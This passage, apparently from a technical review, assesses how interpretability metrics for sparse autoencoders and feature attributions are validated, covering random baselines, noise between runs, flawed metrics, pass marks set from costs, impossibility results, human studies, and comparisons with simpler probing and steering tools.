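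### Freezing parts of the SAE

The second experiment uses real activations, mainly from the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each latent activates, and a decoder, which holds the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. The researchers compared fully trained SAEs with three partly random ones:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions stay random and only the encoder learns.
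- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They scored each SAE in four ways. Explained variance measures reconstruction, and the automated interpretability score uses 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts for each latent. Probing tests how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as a person's profession. Editing tests whether swapping latents can make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5.

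These are the results for BatchTopK, a design that picks the largest latents across a whole batch of inputs:

| SAE | Explained variance | Automated interpretability | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
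| Guessing, or no effect | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports in its abstract that partly random SAEs "match" trained ones, scoring 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. No single partly random SAE achieved all three results. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly on editing, and the editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse on probing.

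The fully frozen versions also fell well short on other measures. With JumpReLU, another popular design, they explained 0.58 and 0.60 of the variance, while the trained SAE explained 0.85. The frozen decoder in the table scored only 0.05 higher on editing than an edit that does nothing, while the trained SAE scored 0.22 higher.

Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the random baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The paper describes the non-significant gaps as roughly a quarter of the probing and editing comparisons, but 19 of 60 is nearly a third. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so some of the non-significant gaps may also be real. The editing comparisons outside Gemma's twelfth layer are hard to interpret because even the trained SAEs scored only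 0.51 to 0.53 there.

### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

The closest results on interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is also the least random. At the limit of 0.8, a direction of length 1 has the form

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u ,$$

where $d_0$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. Training can choose $u$ freely, so it controls $0.6^2$, or 36 per cent, of the squared length. A latent could therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

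The researchers calculate that an arbitrary feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction, so the soft-frozen SAE cannot recover most features by the 0.8 standard. It may still learn something about them, since a similarity of 0.6 is far from random.

They also tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves about 10 per cent of the squared length free. The editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the researchers take this stability as a sign that the metric is insensitive to what the SAE learns. But with the same kind of random start and no movement, the editing score was 0.56. Explained variance was 0.43, compared with 0.69 at the 0.95 limit, so small learned movements evidently matter a great deal. The conclusion depends on how the researchers construct the random baseline, as it does in the dispute over SAE reconstruction errors.

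The two frozen decoders have another weakness as a comparison. Automated interpretability and probing depend only on when latents activate, which is the encoder's job, and in both cases the encoder was free to learn. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling the decoder of a trained SAE, so that each latent had the wrong direction, and by building an SAE with random weights that activated equally many latents:

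| Metric | Trained | Decoder shuffled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

Shuffling made no difference to the first two metrics, so we shouldn't expect a random decoder to lower them much either. The frozen encoder is a fairer test for both, and it did clearly worse. Even so, about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7, including one for the names of sports teams. The researchers suspect that in a dictionary of 73,728 latents, some will match a concept by chance.

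The random SAE's interpretability score of 0.694 is less impressive than it looks. Always answering "no" on this *SAEBench* test scores about 0.71.

The paper's February 2026 abstract concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The later version instead concludes that the metrics are "insufficient to certify meaningful feature learning". The evidence from Gemma supports the later conclusion better. If a partly random SAE scores highly on a metric, a high score is weak evidence of learning, but the trained SAE may still have learned real features.

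The later version recommends that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three partly random versions alongside it, use several random seeds where possible, and report the gap on each metric instead of a single pass or fail.

### How much scores vary between runs

A gap of 0.02 between a trained and a partly random SAE matters only if it is larger than the noise in the metric. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The automated interpretability scores had a standard deviation $s$ of 0.004. For two SAEs scored once each, the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95 per cent level is

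$$|\Delta|^{*}=t_{0.025,4}\;s\sqrt{2}\approx 3.93\,s ,$$

or 0.016. The factor is larger than the usual 2.77 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

The difference between 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one could be noise. It would be small but real by Chanin's standard for scores averaged over 1,000 latents, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used 200. When Chanin also used 200, the standard deviation was about 0.010, which puts the smallest reliable difference at about 0.04. This threshold is only a guide, because the two tests also use different mixes of texts.

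For probing with one latent, the smallest reliable difference was 0.035, larger than the 0.03 gap reported in the abstract. These thresholds cover only the noise from scoring one SAE repeatedly. Retraining the SAE adds more noise, and the fully trained SAE's probing score had a standard deviation of 0.026 across its three training runs.

Noise is an even bigger problem for researchers who compare similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other metrics, including probing with one latent, a different variant scored best for each seed. The most reliable metric in the audit was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. With one latent, it can reliably detect differences as small as 0.004.

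### Two metrics that get worse with training

The last two metrics in the table of shuffled and random SAEs have a more serious fault. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) tests whether an SAE separates related concepts. The evaluator trains a probe for each of several professions, then switches off the latents whose removal most damages one probe. The score is the damage to that probe minus the average damage to the others.

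Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data where every doctor is a man. The probe may detect gender instead of profession. The evaluator switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's lost accuracy returns on balanced data.

Chanin repeatedly saved copies of four SAEs during training and scored each copy. With 500 latents switched off, both metrics fell during training, so barely trained SAEs scored higher than finished ones. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs at its standard setting of ten latents.

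A falling score could mean that training makes SAEs worse in some way, so Chanin also tested the metrics on artificial data with known features, using 35 SAEs and measuring how closely their directions matched the true ones. With 500 latents switched off, SCR correlated at −0.64 with that match, so better SAEs tended to score lower. With ten switched off, the correlation was positive, but a perfect SAE still scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP's correlation with the match was near zero at ten latents (−0.03) and positive at 500 (0.60), even though TPP scores fell during training at 500.

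Both metrics still drop almost to zero for a random SAE. A researcher who asked only whether a metric separates trained SAEs from random ones would have approved both, but most real decisions are between SAEs that have all learned something.

Probing did better on the artificial data. With up to 16 latents, its correlation with the truth was between 0.48 and 0.87 for features that the SAEs had room to learn. But probing accuracy has a ceiling, and with 16 latents nearly every trained SAE was close to it, identifying single features with over 99 per cent accuracy even though the SAEs' match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

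### Making a description slightly wrong

A good metric should also respond to small errors. Oikarinen and colleagues check this with two label tests, which make a correct description too narrow or too broad. If a neuron activates on dogs and cats, the correct description "pets" should score higher than "dogs", which is too narrow, or "animals", which is too broad.

Suppose a neuron activates only on dogs and cats. The label "animals" has perfect recall, because all the activating inputs are animals. The label "dogs" has perfect precision if every dog activates the neuron. Researchers who show people a neuron's top images and ask whether the description fits are measuring recall, which is roughly how human raters judged the labels in Network Dissection.

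The missing-labels test automates the first kind of error. If $c_i$ is 1 when input $i$ fits the description and 0 otherwise, the test replaces it with

$$c_i^{-}=\begin{cases}c_i & \text{with probability } 0.5\\ 0 & \text{with probability } 0.5\end{cases}$$

and checks whether the score falls. The extra-labels test doubles the labels instead.

A worked example shows why both tests are necessary. Suppose a latent activates on 100 of 10,000 inputs:

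| The description fits | Recall | Precision | AUC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly those 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| only 50 of them | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| those 100 and 100 others | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.995 | 0.50 |

AUC hardly changes when the description is twice as broad as it should be, because the 100 inputs it wrongly includes are few among the 9,900 that do not activate the latent. AUC is among the metrics that fail in experiments by Oikarinen and colleagues. Only IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve pass both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable.

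These tests check whether a metric identifies accurate descriptions, not whether the model learned the feature. A latent in a random model that activates only on "papers" has a perfectly accurate description, so IoU and F1 would both give that description the top score.

### Changing one thing in an image

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) designed a metric that should be hard to score well on by chance. They trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and tested whether the latents respond when one attribute of a picture changes.

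The MATCHScore measures how well latents match attributes that people have labelled in photographs, such as a striped belly on a bird. For each attribute, the method finds the latent whose activations best match the labels. It then sets aside the photographs that latent accounts for and looks for another to cover the rest, up to a total of three latents. The MATCHScore is the average F1 score of these matches.

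A larger dictionary has more latents that might match by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE when they compare dictionaries of different sizes, which makes the result a gap score. They also show an upper bound, the score of ordinary classifiers trained directly on the image model's output, and the SAEs scored well below those classifiers.

A match can still be misleading, for example if a latent responds to a background that often appears behind striped birds. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute and leave the rest of the picture alone, and checked the results with a classifier and by hand. If a solid belly becomes striped, the latents matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score is

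$$\mathrm{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}} ,$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the latents for the added attribute and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the average change for the removed one. Each set of latents counts as on (1) if any of its members is active and off (0) if none is. A perfect response therefore scores $1-(-1)=2$, and latents that do not respond score 0. In a second set of pictures, of everyday scenes, the generator only removed objects, so the highest possible score there is 1.

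TAPAScore was close to zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, and clearly higher for trained SAEs. MATCHScore was also lower for these two baselines, though not zero. Three older metrics were worse at distinguishing the baselines from trained SAEs. One, which measures whether the images that activate a latent resemble each other, hardly differed between them. Another failed on the bird images but not on the everyday scenes, and the third was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. The first two were designed for single latents, so averaging them over a whole SAE may not be a fair test.

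The two new scores sometimes disagreed. On the bird photographs, TopK SAEs matched the labels better as their dictionaries grew to 2,048 latents, even after Klotz and colleagues subtracted the untrained score. But TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply. Subtracting the untrained score corrected for chance matches, but not for latents that respond to something that merely accompanies the attribute.

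An untrained SAE is an easier baseline to beat than the partly frozen SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which Klotz and colleagues did not test. They also used only trained image models, so an SAE on a random image model might get an equally high TAPAScore. The method also needs labelled attributes and edited pictures, so it cannot score a latent for an attribute that nobody has labelled.

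## What a score can support when deciding whether to trust an explanation

Whether a score is good enough depends on its use. Dropping a useless attribution method takes much less evidence than relying on one heat map to clear a cancer detector for use. The table lists four decisions.

| Decision | Reading to use | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Discard a method | Gap or p-value against random explanations and random models | Any working method should beat these, so a clear failure is enough |
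| Choose between methods for one model | Difference in raw scores on the same inputs, with its margin of error | All the candidates face the same limits |
| Compare models | Scaled score, with the floor, ceiling and chance level | The limits differ between models |
| Act on one explanation | Probability that it is right, against a pass mark set by costs | An explanation can beat its rivals and still be wrong |

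Discarding a method is the easiest decision for a score to support. If the method misses a planted feature that the network certainly uses, its scores elsewhere hardly matter. But the test has to be fair. A comparison with only twenty random models can miss a real difference, and testing on photographs with one object in the centre can make a good method look bad.

Researchers choosing between methods need to check that the difference in scores is larger than the noise in the metric. If they average over many inputs, they should also check whether the same method does best on scaled scores.

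### A percentile is not a probability of being right

An explanation at the 95th percentile outscores 95 per cent of the comparison set, but that does not make it 95 per cent likely to be faithful. That probability also depends on what share of the method's explanations are faithful and how often unfaithful ones score as high.

Suppose a method produces 1,000 explanations, of which 100 are faithful, and 80 of the faithful ones reach the 95th percentile of the random baseline. If the 900 unfaithful ones score like random draws, 5 per cent of them, or 45, also reach it. Then 80 of the 125 explanations that pass, or 64 per cent, are faithful.

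Unfaithful explanations may do much better than random draws, however. A heat map that outlines the main object will often beat scattered pixels, whether or not the network uses the object's outline. If 30 per cent of the unfaithful explanations pass, 270 of them join the 80 faithful ones, and a passing explanation is faithful only 23 per cent of the time. In general,

$$P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{bt}{bt+(1-b)u},$$

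where $b$ is the share of explanations that are faithful, $t$ is the share of faithful ones that pass, and $u$ is the share of unfaithful ones that pass. If half of the explanations were faithful to begin with, the two answers would be 94 and 73 per cent.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give an example of structured errors. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, and made some rely on a hospital tag in the image. For those networks, maps from Integrated Gradients had a structural similarity of 0.67 to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. For networks that hardly used the tag, the similarity was still 0.46, whereas two random images would score close to zero. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a network relied on it when it hardly did.

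Failing the test is more informative in this example. Only 2 to 3 per cent of the explanations that fail are faithful, compared with 10 per cent of all the explanations. The share among those that fail hardly depends on how the unfaithful ones behave.

### Setting the pass mark from costs

Someone deciding whether to act on an explanation can make two mistakes. Let $C_T$ be the cost of trusting a wrong explanation, $C_R$ the cost of rejecting a right one, and $p$ the probability that the explanation is right. Trusting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_T$, and rejecting it has an expected cost of $pC_R$. Trusting is therefore cheaper when

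$$p>\frac{C_T}{C_T+C_R}.$$

Suppose a heat map suggests that a hospital's cancer detector relies on the tumour rather than a watermark. The hospital will deploy a faulty detector if it wrongly trusts the map, or run an unnecessary week of tests if it wrongly rejects it. If the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second, the pass mark is 90 per cent, and neither 64 nor 23 per cent is enough. For an engineer who only wants a hint about which images to check by hand, wrongly trusting the map might be a quarter as bad as wrongly rejecting it. The pass mark would then be 20 per cent, and both figures would pass.

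When only 10 per cent of explanations are faithful, it is hard for a pass to make an explanation 90 per cent likely to be faithful. The odds that it is faithful must rise from 1:9 to 9:1, so faithful explanations must pass 81 times as often as unfaithful ones. In the example, they pass 16 times as often if the unfaithful ones are random, and 2.7 times as often if they are structured.

Passing a second, independent test with the same pass rates would raise the 64 per cent to 97 and the 23 per cent to 44. But two deletion metrics that use the same reference input are not independent, since the same strange images can mislead both. A planted-feature test or a direct experiment on the model would add more evidence than a second deletion metric.

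Planted tests can also give estimates of $t$ and $u$, although the rates may differ on natural data. The base rate $b$ is harder to estimate, because nobody knows what fraction of a method's explanations of an ordinary model are faithful. A user can still try several plausible values of $b$ and see whether the decision changes.

A limited search found no laboratory or regulatory document from 2026 that states a pass mark for interpretability evidence. The closest match was an automated filter described in *White-Box Interpretability*, which summarises Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Mythos Preview. The filter flagged training transcripts with feature activations at the 99th percentile. A cut-off like this helps reviewers decide what to read first, but it would pick out the strongest activations even if the features' descriptions were wrong.

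### When a correct attribution answers a different question

An attribution can be correct by its own definition and still mislead someone who wants to know something else. People often want to know what would happen if a feature changed a little, such as whether a slightly higher income would help a loan application. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods cannot guarantee a better answer to such questions than guessing.

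Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a reference input, or its average output over several reference inputs. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that the models can combine any behaviour near the input with simple straight-line pieces further away, as neural networks can, and that some reference values lie outside the small range the user is asking about.

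A model with one feature shows the problem. Suppose the feature's value is 1, the reference input is 0, and the output is 1 at the input and 0 at the reference input. Completeness then fixes the attribution at 1, but the model could behave in any of these ways:

- The output rises steadily from 0 to 1 and keeps rising, so increasing the feature raises it.
- The output climbs to 2 halfway, then falls to 1 and keeps falling, so increasing the feature lowers it.
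- The output reaches 1 halfway and stays there, so a small change has no effect.

Nobody can tell these models apart from the attribution alone. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same is true for any two behaviours near the input. Whatever rule a user applies to the attribution,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is the probability that the rule detects a behaviour the model has, and specificity is the probability that it correctly reports that a behaviour is absent. Both are worst-case values across all the models under consideration. A coin flip scores 0.5 on each, which already reaches the limit.

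The worst case may be a model that training would never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test treated each pixel as a separate feature, which is stricter than most uses of a heat map.

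*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar weakness by steering 116 SAE latents and comparing each latent's effect with its attributions. With a linear probe, SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions correlated at 0.26 with the size of the effect, but at about zero with its direction. The probe's own weights correlated at 0.41 with the direction.

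A user with access to the model can often avoid the problem by changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output can never change faster than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether a 5 per cent change in the feature can move the output by more than 1 per cent. Under Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random trials would detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. Testing ten features changing together would take roughly 20,000 trials. Attributions may still help the user decide which features to test.

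### Whether explanations help people find faults

People also have to be able to use an explanation. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) showed 1,150 people images along with a classifier's predictions, usually with heat maps. The participants then predicted the classifier's output on new images without heat maps. The usefulness score divides the accuracy of people who had seen maps by the accuracy of people who hadn't, so 1 means the maps made no difference. A control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching regions and had nothing to do with the classifier.

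In one task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. GradCAM had a usefulness score of 1.34, while the control maps scored 0.95. In another, the classifier separated two families of leaves that are hard to tell apart by shape, and the best methods scored 1.13. Plain gradients were among the worst methods for the huskies and among the best for the leaves. In the third task, the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no method helped people predict its answers. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which parts of an image the classifier uses but not what it detects there, which is little help when the highlighted parts of both foxes look alike.

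Deletion scores did not predict which methods were useful. In the two tasks where heat maps helped, the least useful methods were among the most faithful by that metric. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that insertion and another faithfulness metric, μFidelity, predicted usefulness no better. Six methods and three tasks are too few to show that faithfulness is unimportant, but a manager should not assume that a better deletion score means staff will understand the model better.

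It is harder to find a fault that nobody suspects. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The faulty version relied on an artificial signal in the images, and some participants received a warning about such signals. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, warning |
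|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led people to reject the faulty model conclusively without a warning, and that only TCAV did with a warning. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV still lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4. The training images lowered both ratings, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. In an earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants rejected models with other bugs more convincingly than a model that relied on the background.

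Recent studies of AI advice also found that explanations helped little or not at all. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0 per cent of questions correctly on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence rose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations changed how often people followed the AI but not how often they were right.

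*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations made people 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points more likely to follow correct advice or override wrong advice, but found no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice. The type of explanation may matter. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which showing people similar examples improved their performance but highlighting important features did not.

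### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

A comparison between methods should include the simplest tool that could do the job, which is usually harder to beat than a random model. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 classification datasets and trained probes on a language model's activations, using five ordinary methods such as logistic regression. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its accuracy on separate test data. They then repeated the process with probes built on SAE latents added to the options.

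The SAE probes were chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly. They also did not improve results overall when training data were scarce or unbalanced, and they did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong. One latent identified the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. Its high score was valid only for text similar to the original test text.

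The strength of the baseline made a large difference to how well SAE probes scored. SAE probes that read a whole text beat ordinary probes that read only its last word on 19.6 per cent of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probes read the whole text too, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent. They caution that probing is only one use of SAEs, and that even a model's true features might not improve probing much.

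*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detecting a concept in text and steering, which means changing a model's activations so that the model writes about the concept. For detection, SAE latents chosen by their existing descriptions had an average AUC of 0.695. A direction computed as the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the concept scored 0.942, and a method that only counts words scored 0.914. Choosing the latents with labelled examples raised the SAE score to 0.917, so much of the original shortfall came from how the latents were chosen. But the same change slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157 out of 2, so a latent that detects a concept well may still be poor at making the model write about it.

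Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that researchers should choose latents by their effect on the output. They amplified each latent, checked whether the words associated with it became more likely, and discarded latents with little effect. The table compares their steering scores with those from *AxBench* for two layers of Gemma-2-9B. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute.

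| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, best filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it came from their set-up, because their SAEs beat the *AxBench* figures even without filtering. Within that set-up, the filter multiplied the score by about 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. It also removed the concepts whose latents were hardest to steer with, while the rival methods were tested on every concept.

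Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled latents by matching them to users' tags on forum posts. Steering with the best-matched latents worked almost as well as LoRA but less well than prompting. They too tested only the latent-label pairs they had selected, and prompting also did better on these labels, perhaps because they were simpler. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the latents most correlated with a behaviour are not the best for steering. Someone who wants to steer a model should therefore try a prompt first, then choose latents by testing how well they steer.

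SAEs may still be useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues used them to discover wrong labels in a grammar dataset. In another dataset, they found that text written by AI ended in a full stop more often than text written by people. Logistic regression could also reveal both problems, but the researchers had already noticed them with an SAE, so this does not show that they would have found them without one.
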